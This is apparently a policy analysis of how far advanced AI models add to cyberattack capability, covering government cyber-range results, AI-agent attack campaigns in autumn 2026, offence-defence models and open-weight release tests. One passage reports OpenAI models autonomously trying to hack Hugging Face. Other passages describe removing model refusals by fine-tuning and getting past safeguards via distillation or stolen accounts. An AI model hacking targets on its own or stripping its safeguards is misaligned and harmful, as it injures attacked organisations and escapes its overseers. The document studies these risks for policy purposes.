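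If Fort is right, Mythos adds little to what a team that already has such a system can discover. A criminal without one starts from a much weaker baseline and could gain far more. This difference shrinks once somebody publishes a ready-made attack system that anyone can download, as happened in July.

The small models did worse at exploits. Mythos's attack on FreeBSD was too long to send at once, so Mythos split it across 15 messages. None of the small models proposed this, even after Fort described the constraint. Several suggested other plausible-looking solutions, but nobody tested them. Epoch AI also found the clearest jump in exploit capability, so the two analyses agree more than a reader would expect from their titles.

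Fort's result also makes Anthropic's claim in the Fable 5 dispute more believable. Anthropic said many models could find the flaws in the code that Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5. Those flaws were known or planted, and Fort tested the small models in a similar way, though not on Amazon's code.

### Government tests on simulated networks

An attacker usually has to do more than write one exploit, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a series of steps without help. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security controls and no planted way in.

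| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Its estimate three months earlier was a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Both were so close to perfect on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits.

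The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing body. The assessment also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. It scored 32%, which includes credit for partial progress. It never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. An expert might be able to finish a partial exploit, but a beginner could not use one.

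Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. An attacker can therefore use it without bypassing them, so its abilities belong in the baseline for judging how much uplift an attacker gains by bypassing the safeguards of any stronger model.

By September the strongest models had improved again. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on the same exploit benchmark in OpenAI's tests and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities by itself. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

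AISI and CAISI switch off the leading American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results show roughly what someone who fully bypassed the safeguards could do, rather than what an ordinary user can do. OpenAI says that in its own testing, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related bypass attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy, and that no security team was watching the network.

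The lack of a security team on the test range may be the most important limitation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. The success rate rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% for avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. A range without defenders measures the skills that improved but not the ability to avoid detection, so it probably exaggerates how much more dangerous the new model is to a well-guarded company. The range is more realistic for the many companies that aren't well guarded.

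These tests are still the best evidence on marginal uplift between models, because every model faces the same task. They also show how quickly a verdict on marginal uplift can become outdated. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges, about five months after the US government took Mythos 5 off the market. Access to Mythos 5 without safeguards would have helped an attacker a lot in June, but it helps much less once attackers can download a comparable model.

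### The autumn figures

Models can improve for a long time before criminals use them. On 3 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had seen a surge in vulnerabilities discovered but no corresponding rise in exploitation.

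Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks" had hit organisations in several sectors. These frameworks are software that lets a language model run hacking tools and use the results to choose the next step. Security teams built them for authorised testing, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC didn't give the number of attacks, so its statement doesn't show how large the rise was.

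According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. AI is the suspected cause of many of the breaches. The nearly eightfold rise is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but the number of reports can exceed the number of attacks, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file a report.

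The public record for 2026 contained more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If attackers exploit the same share of vulnerabilities while the total doubles, the number they exploit also doubles. If that share is 1.4%, they exploited 1,400 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, when the total was below 50,000. Attackers therefore exploited at least 700 more vulnerabilities in 2026, with six weeks of the year still to go.

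The steady share is a little surprising. If AI had mostly found flaws too trivial for criminals to exploit, the number exploited would have stayed near 700 and the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. Either the new flaws are as useful to attackers as the old ones, or attackers have become better at exploiting published flaws. The share could still rise, since attackers have had only weeks to work on the most recent flaws.

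The count of 1,400 exploited vulnerabilities doesn't show whether attacks rose or fell, because a flaw used against 10,000 companies counts the same as a flaw used against one. Companies do have twice as many dangerous flaws to repair, and whether they can repair them fast enough depends partly on how much AI helps defenders.

### What the agents did and what people did

Most of the autumn's warnings involve ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing networks that was released in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) describes its history. Malicious use began by August, and ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the count does show that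 removing the official copy did little to stop the tool from spreading.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning about such tools, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against governments, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. (An executive order requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) AI agents carried out several stages of these attacks, from first surveying a target to stealing data. They quickly changed requests that failed and tried any passwords or keys they found. According to ThreatRoundup, people still picked the targets and supervised the runs. The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were.

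The best-documented victim is the European Commission, which detected what its spokesman called an "AI-generated cyber campaign" on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so the attackers may not have directly caused all the disruption. Investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

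Nobody has published a step-by-step account of what the agent did inside the Commission's systems. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the NCSC's general account of attacks on British victims, in which agents tried to find and exploit weaknesses in an organisation's public-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others left a foothold inside the network for an agent or a person to use later. This division of labour fits the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which the agent never got into the internal network by itself.

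An attack can also involve less human direction. In July, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Hugging Face fended them off with real effort and some help from open-weight models. The incident is evidence of what models can attempt against a live, defended target, which the government's ranges don't test. It is weak evidence about uplift to criminals, because it doesn't show that any criminal gained from it.

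### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

AI agents can give attackers uplift even when they exploit no new weaknesses and use no new tools, because uplift includes gains in speed, scale and cost. The NCSC says that the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability", but also that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents use tools any typical attacker already had.

Suppose a criminal looks for forgotten passwords and similar lapses by hand. Each company takes about a week, so the criminal checks 50 a year and breaks into 5 of them, or 10%. With an agent that costs $50 per company, the same criminal could check 1,000 a year. If the agent succeeded only 4% of the time, there would still be 40 break-ins, at a cost of $1,250 each. The harm would be eight times as great despite the lower success rate, even though the criminal could have found any of those weaknesses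 by hand.

Many weaknesses were harmless only because no attacker had taken the time to find them. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can now find in minutes. It also says that basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. That doesn't reduce the uplift, because without agents the victims would have had the same weaknesses, but fewer criminals would have found them.

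This is a problem for the zero rule in Anthropic's severity scale. A grader who asked only whether older tools could find the same weaknesses would give a zero to a bypass that enabled attacks like those in the autumn. The grader should also ask whether the older tools are as fast and cheap. By December they may be, because they now include ARTEX running on a free model.

### What caused the rise?

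AI agents probably explain a good part of the autumn's rise in attacks. Investigators have seen them used in attacks in several countries, and the rise began soon after a free attack framework appeared. But the rise alone doesn't show how much AI helped the attackers.

Some attackers who used ARTEX would otherwise have attacked with other tools, so a count of attacks involving ARTEX would overstate what AI added. Japan's figures don't have this problem because they cover breaches by unauthorised access whether or not AI was used. But the total also depends on how many breaches victims detect. Agents leave conspicuous traces, and ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's logs. If victims used to notice 20% of break-ins and now notice 60%, reports would triple even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

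The surge in newly published vulnerabilities may also have contributed to the increase in attacks, since it gives attackers more flaws to exploit whether or not they use AI themselves. Much of the surge comes from defenders using AI to search their own software, so AI may have increased attacks partly through efforts to prevent them. Blocking criminals' access to models would not undo that part of the increase.

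Some apparent attacks were technical faults. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials attributed to such faults most of the widespread US outages in November, which affected Microsoft and several federal agencies. But the Agriculture Department reported a security incident, and the cybersecurity agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

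Even a reliable estimate of AI's total effect would not show how much any one model contributed. ARTEX came out in July, Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights the same month, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September, so the timing of the attacks can't separate the models' effects. The NCSC's mention of open models and illegal resellers suggests that attackers get models in at least two ways. A developer can close a reseller's account, but it can't withdraw a model that attackers have already downloaded. Investigators could help by publishing which model each agent was running and whether the attackers had needed a bypass to use it.

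## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from access

A marginal standard has to count what a model adds for defenders as well as for attackers. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, and repairing a flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, including those who have never used AI. The marginal harm is therefore the harm that attackers do with the model minus the harm that defenders prevent with it. If defenders prevent more harm than attackers do, the marginal harm is negative, and blocking the model would increase the damage.

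### A hundred flaws

Suppose a company's software has 100 undiscovered flaws. In a year, defenders find and patch 15 of them, and attackers find 10% of the other 85. That leaves 8.5 exposed flaws, which attackers know about and nobody has patched.

Now suppose both sides get a strong model. Defenders patch 40 flaws and attackers find 50% of the other 60, so 30 are exposed. Defenders are patching almost three times as many flaws as before, but the company is much less safe. If defenders patch 95 instead, only 2.5 are exposed. The table adds two cases in which only one side has the model.

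| Who has the model | Flaws patched | Share of the rest that attackers find | Flaws exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Attackers only | 15 | 50% | 42.5 |
| Defenders only | 40 | 10% | 6 |
| Both | 40 | 50% | 30 |
| Both, with much faster patching | 95 | 50% | 2.5 |

When attackers can find half of whatever is left, defenders have to patch 83 flaws just to get back to 8.5.

The figures fit a formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, proposed for flaws that a software maker doesn't know about:

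exposed flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

*N* is the total number of flaws, *D* is the number that defenders find, and *A* is the number that attackers would find if defenders did nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider what happens when both sides search harder. If each side finds 10 of 100 flaws (*N* = 100, *D* = *A* = 10), attackers find 9 that defenders have missed. That number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, and falls back to 9 when each finds 90. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so attackers have plenty of unpatched ones to use. Later, defenders have few flaws left to find. Better tools for both sides should therefore favour attackers at first and defenders eventually. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of ground invasions, in which a small army leaves gaps along a border that a larger army could fill.

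The formula assumes that defenders patch every flaw they find, which is no longer a safe simplification. If a model helps defenders find 95 flaws but they have time to patch only 40, the other 55 are still open to attack. Which side gains from a model therefore depends on patching, and can't be determined by testing only how well the model finds flaws.

Patches also have to reach people's computers. Suppose software makers patch 95 of 100 flaws, but a typical customer installs only 60% of the patches in time. That customer still has 43 flaws, and attackers find half of them, or 21.5. The real number would probably be higher, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes.

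Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is reasonable for long-term policy, but someone deciding whether to release a model this month needs at least a rough answer.

### The dispute over disclosure

On a smaller scale, security researchers have long argued about whether publishing a single flaw helps attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes legal scholar Peter Swire's 2004 argument that openness tends to help defenders of software, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity gets programmers to repair them. An army, by contrast, has little to gain from publishing a map of its minefields.

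A year later Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. He argued that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so patching it barely reduces the number of flaws the attacker can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula supports his conclusion when both sides find few flaws, but not when defenders find most of them.

The industry's usual compromise is to report a vulnerability privately to the software's maker and publish it later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner, so that users have time to update.

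Rescorla's argument looks weaker now that many people search with similar models. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) imply that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries, more than a fifth, duplicate Anthropic's other findings. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), identified 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

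If attackers' models find the same flaws as defenders' models, each patch is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used. In the example, if all 40 patched flaws were among the 50 that attackers would have found, only 10 would be exposed instead of 30. Overlap also makes it riskier to leave a known flaw unpatched, since someone else will probably find it soon.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing knowledge helps defence if attackers would probably have got the knowledge anyway, a good remedy exists and people can adopt it cheaply. Software flaws often meet all these conditions, because a maker can write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Flaws in locks generally do not meet them all. Locksmiths called one researcher irresponsible for publishing, in 2003, a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was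 to stop using master keys.

Knowledge of how to make a virus can be especially dangerous because some viruses have no vaccine. The defensive argument for wide access is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from software security. In 2019 OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, but people's willingness to believe fake news can't be patched like a software flaw. The comparison suits Mythos better, because Mythos finds software flaws. But a researcher who reports a flaw gives the software's maker time to fix it, whereas releasing a model like Mythos makes thousands of flaws easier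 to find at once, and most of the makers have had no warning.

### The case for wide access

Moussouris argues that restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 harmed defence without impeding attackers. In the table, if attackers already have an equally good model, keeping it from defenders leaves 42.5 flaws exposed instead of 30. The argument is sound if attackers have such a model. In June they had models that could find the flaws in Amazon's test, but no public model was as good as Mythos at writing exploits.

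When judging how much a release would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe would consider what attackers can work out for themselves but not what other developers are about to publish. They think each researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make. By that rule, a developer can't justify wide access by saying that a rival will soon release a similar model, but it can point to models that attackers have already downloaded.

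Defenders also need to test their repairs. The surest way to check a patch is to attack the repaired program and see whether the attack still works, which requires something close to an exploit. In *The Defender's Window*, an essay for security teams, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman recommends having an AI agent write a patch, write a test for it and confirm that the flaw no longer reproduces. A classifier that blocks all exploit writing would block part of that work. This is a good argument for letting defenders write exploits for their own software, but it doesn't require giving everyone the same ability.

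Ordinary owners may benefit mostly from routine repairs. Brockman asked the public model GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. He says he wouldn't have known offhand how to configure some of the settings it fixed. Brockman has a commercial interest in promoting the model, and many of the problems were minor, but few people would hire a consultant to check a website like that.

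### The case for restriction

Many organisations patch slowly or not at all. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them trailing-edge organisations and argue that the theory of scaling doesn't describe them, because it assumes defenders will invest more as attackers do. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Such firms have been protected partly because attackers rarely bothered with them, and cheap AI agents remove that protection.

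Old equipment is harder to repair. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed because they have weak defences and outdated protocols. If the maker of a pump controller no longer issues updates, the utility using it won't get patches for newly found flaws. Finding more flaws then helps the utility only if it can afford to replace the controller or disconnect it from the internet.

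Attackers also need only one success, so patching 95 of 100 flaws does little to protect a company that one flaw can bring down. In the best case in the table, attackers have a 50% chance of finding each of the five unpatched flaws. They find 2.5 on average, but the chance that they find at least one is about 97%.

Layers of protection change this a great deal. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, which used four unknown flaws in Windows. If an attack on the company in the example needed any four flaws, attackers would have about a 98% chance of finding enough when nobody had the model, and about 19% after both sides got it and defenders patched 95 flaws. So a well-protected company could gain from wide access even if some flaws always remained, while a company with a single weak barrier might not.

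### What defenders patched in 2026

Anthropic said in May that it had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 Glasswing partners because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. By then, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

Partners with their own staff and code seem to have done well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Powerful models weren't always necessary. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model that was already public.

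Large software makers also began releasing more patches. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own numbers to keep growing for some time. This suggests that a rich company can fix more flaws as it expands its search for them. The number of patches released doesn't show how many customers installed them, and a firm that already struggled to keep up would have more difficulty with five times as many.

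Open-source software has fared much worse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up with its reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%.

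Anthropic's own dashboard shows a higher figure. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. Anthropic should reconcile the two sources, but the patch rate is low in both.

VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the project look worse than it is. Anthropic hasn't yet reported most of those findings to anyone, and nobody has checked whether they are real. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed VulnCheck's total of 217.

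Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers patched only 208 more flaws between the late August update and 2 November, about 90 a month. At that rate, they would need about four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if no new reports arrived. Many of the reports may not need a patch, though. Anthropic sent more than half of them without an independent check, and VulnCheck says curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

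The evidence supports different sides of the argument about access for different defenders. Companies like Mozilla may be moving towards the last row of the table, where patching keeps up with discovery. Volunteer maintainers are closer to the row where both sides have the model and 30 flaws are exposed. Nobody can place them exactly, because nobody knows how many flaws are left. Paying professionals to write patches might help. Red Hat's Lightwell project had repaired 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

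### Giving defenders a head start

Developers have mostly settled on a middle course, giving defenders the strongest abilities before the public. That puts the company in the table's "defenders only" row, with 6 flaws exposed. The lead has to last long enough for patching to catch up. To stay as safe as before once attackers get the model, defenders must have patched 83 flaws. If they have already patched 15 and patch 10 more each month, they need almost seven months. At five a month, they need almost 14.

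OpenAI initially disagreed with Anthropic about how many defenders should get access. In April, soon after Glasswing began, it argued against restricting such models to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). It preferred to equip many verified defenders quickly. By September, OpenAI reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), and promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support.

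Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, which have included Mythos models since October.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
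| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None, because each review involves the US government |

These levels fit the risks fairly well, since most defenders don't need to write exploits. Anthropic also requires applicants to verify their identity and let it monitor their use, with some exceptions for data retention. A criminal could still steal an approved user's account, which is presumably why Anthropic requires users to change their access keys often.

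A more restrictive method gives users a model's results without letting them prompt it. Since August, Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because the user can't ask for an exploit. An attacker could still submit somebody else's code and use the list of flaws, so the method depends on checking that customers own what they scan.

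### Who is left out?

Some capable defenders don't qualify for the access they need. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access from Anthropic, so those who need to write an exploit to prove that a patch works may be refused. A small testing firm with no accreditation or public record of finding flaws must have been in business for a year and employ at least two certified testers. Other defenders can't afford access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says that Mythos requires "a hefty wallet" as well as approval.

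The larger group consists of organisations that lack the skills to use access. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that published knowledge most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. The same zone exists for defenders. Google is probably above it for many flaws because it can find them without help, while a village water utility with no security staff is below it. Businesses that don't install free updates are also unlikely to apply for an access programme.

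These organisations benefit mainly through other people's work, such as when a software maker's patch installs automatically or a company they hire monitors their network. OpenAI is trying to reach some of them by training staff at water systems and local governments. Anthropic is trying to do so by putting Mythos 5 into security products they may already use. Both approaches are more promising than waiting for these organisations to apply for access, but neither replaces outdated equipment such as old pump controllers.

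### How long does the lead last?

Brockman wrote over the summer that open-weight models were only a few months behind the leading models in hacking. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in late August that organisations had only months to prepare. They were about right, as an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on the British government's new test networks by mid-November, roughly seven months after Glasswing began.

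A developer can't lengthen defenders' lead much by itself, because rivals can build similar models even if it keeps its own from attackers. Meserole adds that rivals can do this faster by training a model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers the abilities without the safeguards. Admitting more defenders also gives thieves more accounts to steal, so a programme that reaches more small utilities may give defenders a shorter lead.

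Seven months was too short to repair most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, though it is more than twice the usual 90 days for repairing a reported flaw. Too few people were available to check reports and write patches, as Anthropic said in May. Its main response for open-source projects, a $35 million fund announced in August, consists of credits for using Claude. The credits can pay for drafting and testing patches, but volunteers still have to find time to review them.

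## Open-weight models

Defenders lose their lead when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The developer can't monitor or withdraw copies of those weights, which makes both the absolute and marginal-uplift standards harder to apply.

### How open weights strain both standards

An absolute test has to evaluate an open-weight model without its safeguards, because users can remove them. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its general abilities hardly declined. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing a leading Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

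The no-output rule is useless for open-weight models, since any model that can produce a prohibited answer will eventually produce one. A capability limit still works, but the tester has to predict what the model could do after an attacker has trained it further and given it better tools.

A limit on expected harm has to cover a longer period for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on the developer's servers. Suppose a model adds $5 million of harm a month. The total is $15 million if the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three months, but $120 million if attackers have the weights and use them for two years.

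The marginal standard has a different problem, because an open-weight release permanently raises the baseline. Suppose attackers using the best open-weight model succeed 24% of the time, and a new one raises that to 30%. The new model adds 6 percentage points when its release is being judged, but afterwards the baseline is 30%. A company whose closed model gives attackers the same 30% can then remove its safeguards and truthfully say that this adds no uplift. If the new model had been closed, its developer could have withdrawn it and brought the baseline back to 24%.

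Publishing the weights has benefits that a closed service can't fully match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting, freedom to adapt the model, and protection against a provider changing or retiring it. Some safety research also requires the weights.

### From calls for restriction to monitoring

The policy debate over open-weight models intensified in 2023. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February, and within about a week someone had leaked them online. In July Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2. In September *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger and colleagues, argued that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. It suggested that developers pursue the benefits of openness in other ways, such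 as giving outside researchers controlled access.

One experiment from that autumn shows why supporters of open models weren't persuaded. Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked people at a hackathon to pose as attackers seeking the 1918 influenza virus, and gave them access to both Llama 2 as released and a copy with its refusals trained away. The original mostly refused, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information. That result was alarming by the absolute standard. But no control group worked with only the internet, so the experiment couldn't show how much the model had added, which is what the marginal standard requires.

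Kapoor and colleagues made this criticism of the research in general in February 2024, when they found that most studies of open models had not demonstrated marginal risk. The US government soon adopted similar reasoning. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department to examine open weights, and in July 2024 the department's telecoms agency, the NTIA, reported on how much risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and be ready to act.

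This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. If monitoring detects danger only once such a model has caused harm, the government can restrict only the next one. Monitoring works better if the warning comes from closed models, which have so far reached each level of hacking ability first. The government can test those and decide what to do before an open-weight model catches up.

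The US government has since moved towards promoting American open models. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to encourage their adoption and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI asked before publishing the models' weights in August 2025. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. This is an absolute test because "High" is a fixed level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, it means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second question, a marginal test, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

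To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took the role of a skilled attacking team with at least a million dollars' worth of computing but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Their work had three parts.

1. **Removing refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests.
2. **Improving its biology.** They trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert questions on biology. Debugging laboratory protocols was its weakest skill, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.
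3. **Improving its hacking.** They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They also gave it a browser, with the sites that published solutions blocked.

The training improved the model's performance in biology a lot, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model scored above the human expert baseline on one set of questions about biological threats but still fell short of experts at debugging protocols.

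Fine-tuning made almost no difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The model had never refused hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. On simulated networks it completed nothing without hints, and neither did o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Someone privately searching public code for vulnerabilities might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably expose an attacker.

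OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below its "High" capability threshold and added little to what open models could already do. The second conclusion depends heavily on which open models are used for comparison.

| What the team compared | Result in biology |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's own tests, worse on the rest |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss, with browsing, with rival open models as released | Generally the most capable |
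| Ordinary gpt-oss, without browsing, with rival open models as released | On most tests, a rival scored as well or nearly as well |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss with fine-tuned rivals | Not tested |

The model card's answer to the marginal question relies on the third row, which treats the models alike but isn't the worst case that the study set out to measure. The second row uses the worst case for gpt-oss but not for its rivals. It therefore exaggerates what gpt-oss adds, because an attacker could also remove a rival's refusals and give it a browser. A fourth comparison, using the worst case for every model, would have been the best one and would probably have put the increase between those in the second and third rows. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is missing and say they couldn't afford to fine-tune every rival.

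Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps answer the absolute question, since OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", but o3 is a poor baseline for measuring marginal uplift. The team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get through a bypass, but OpenAI could monitor o3's users and shut the model down, and it can't do either with gpt-oss.

The study used only o3 as a baseline for hacking, so it did not establish whether gpt-oss advanced what open models could do there. This omission hardly mattered in 2025, when none of the models tested could complete a simulated attack unaided, but it would matter a great deal now.

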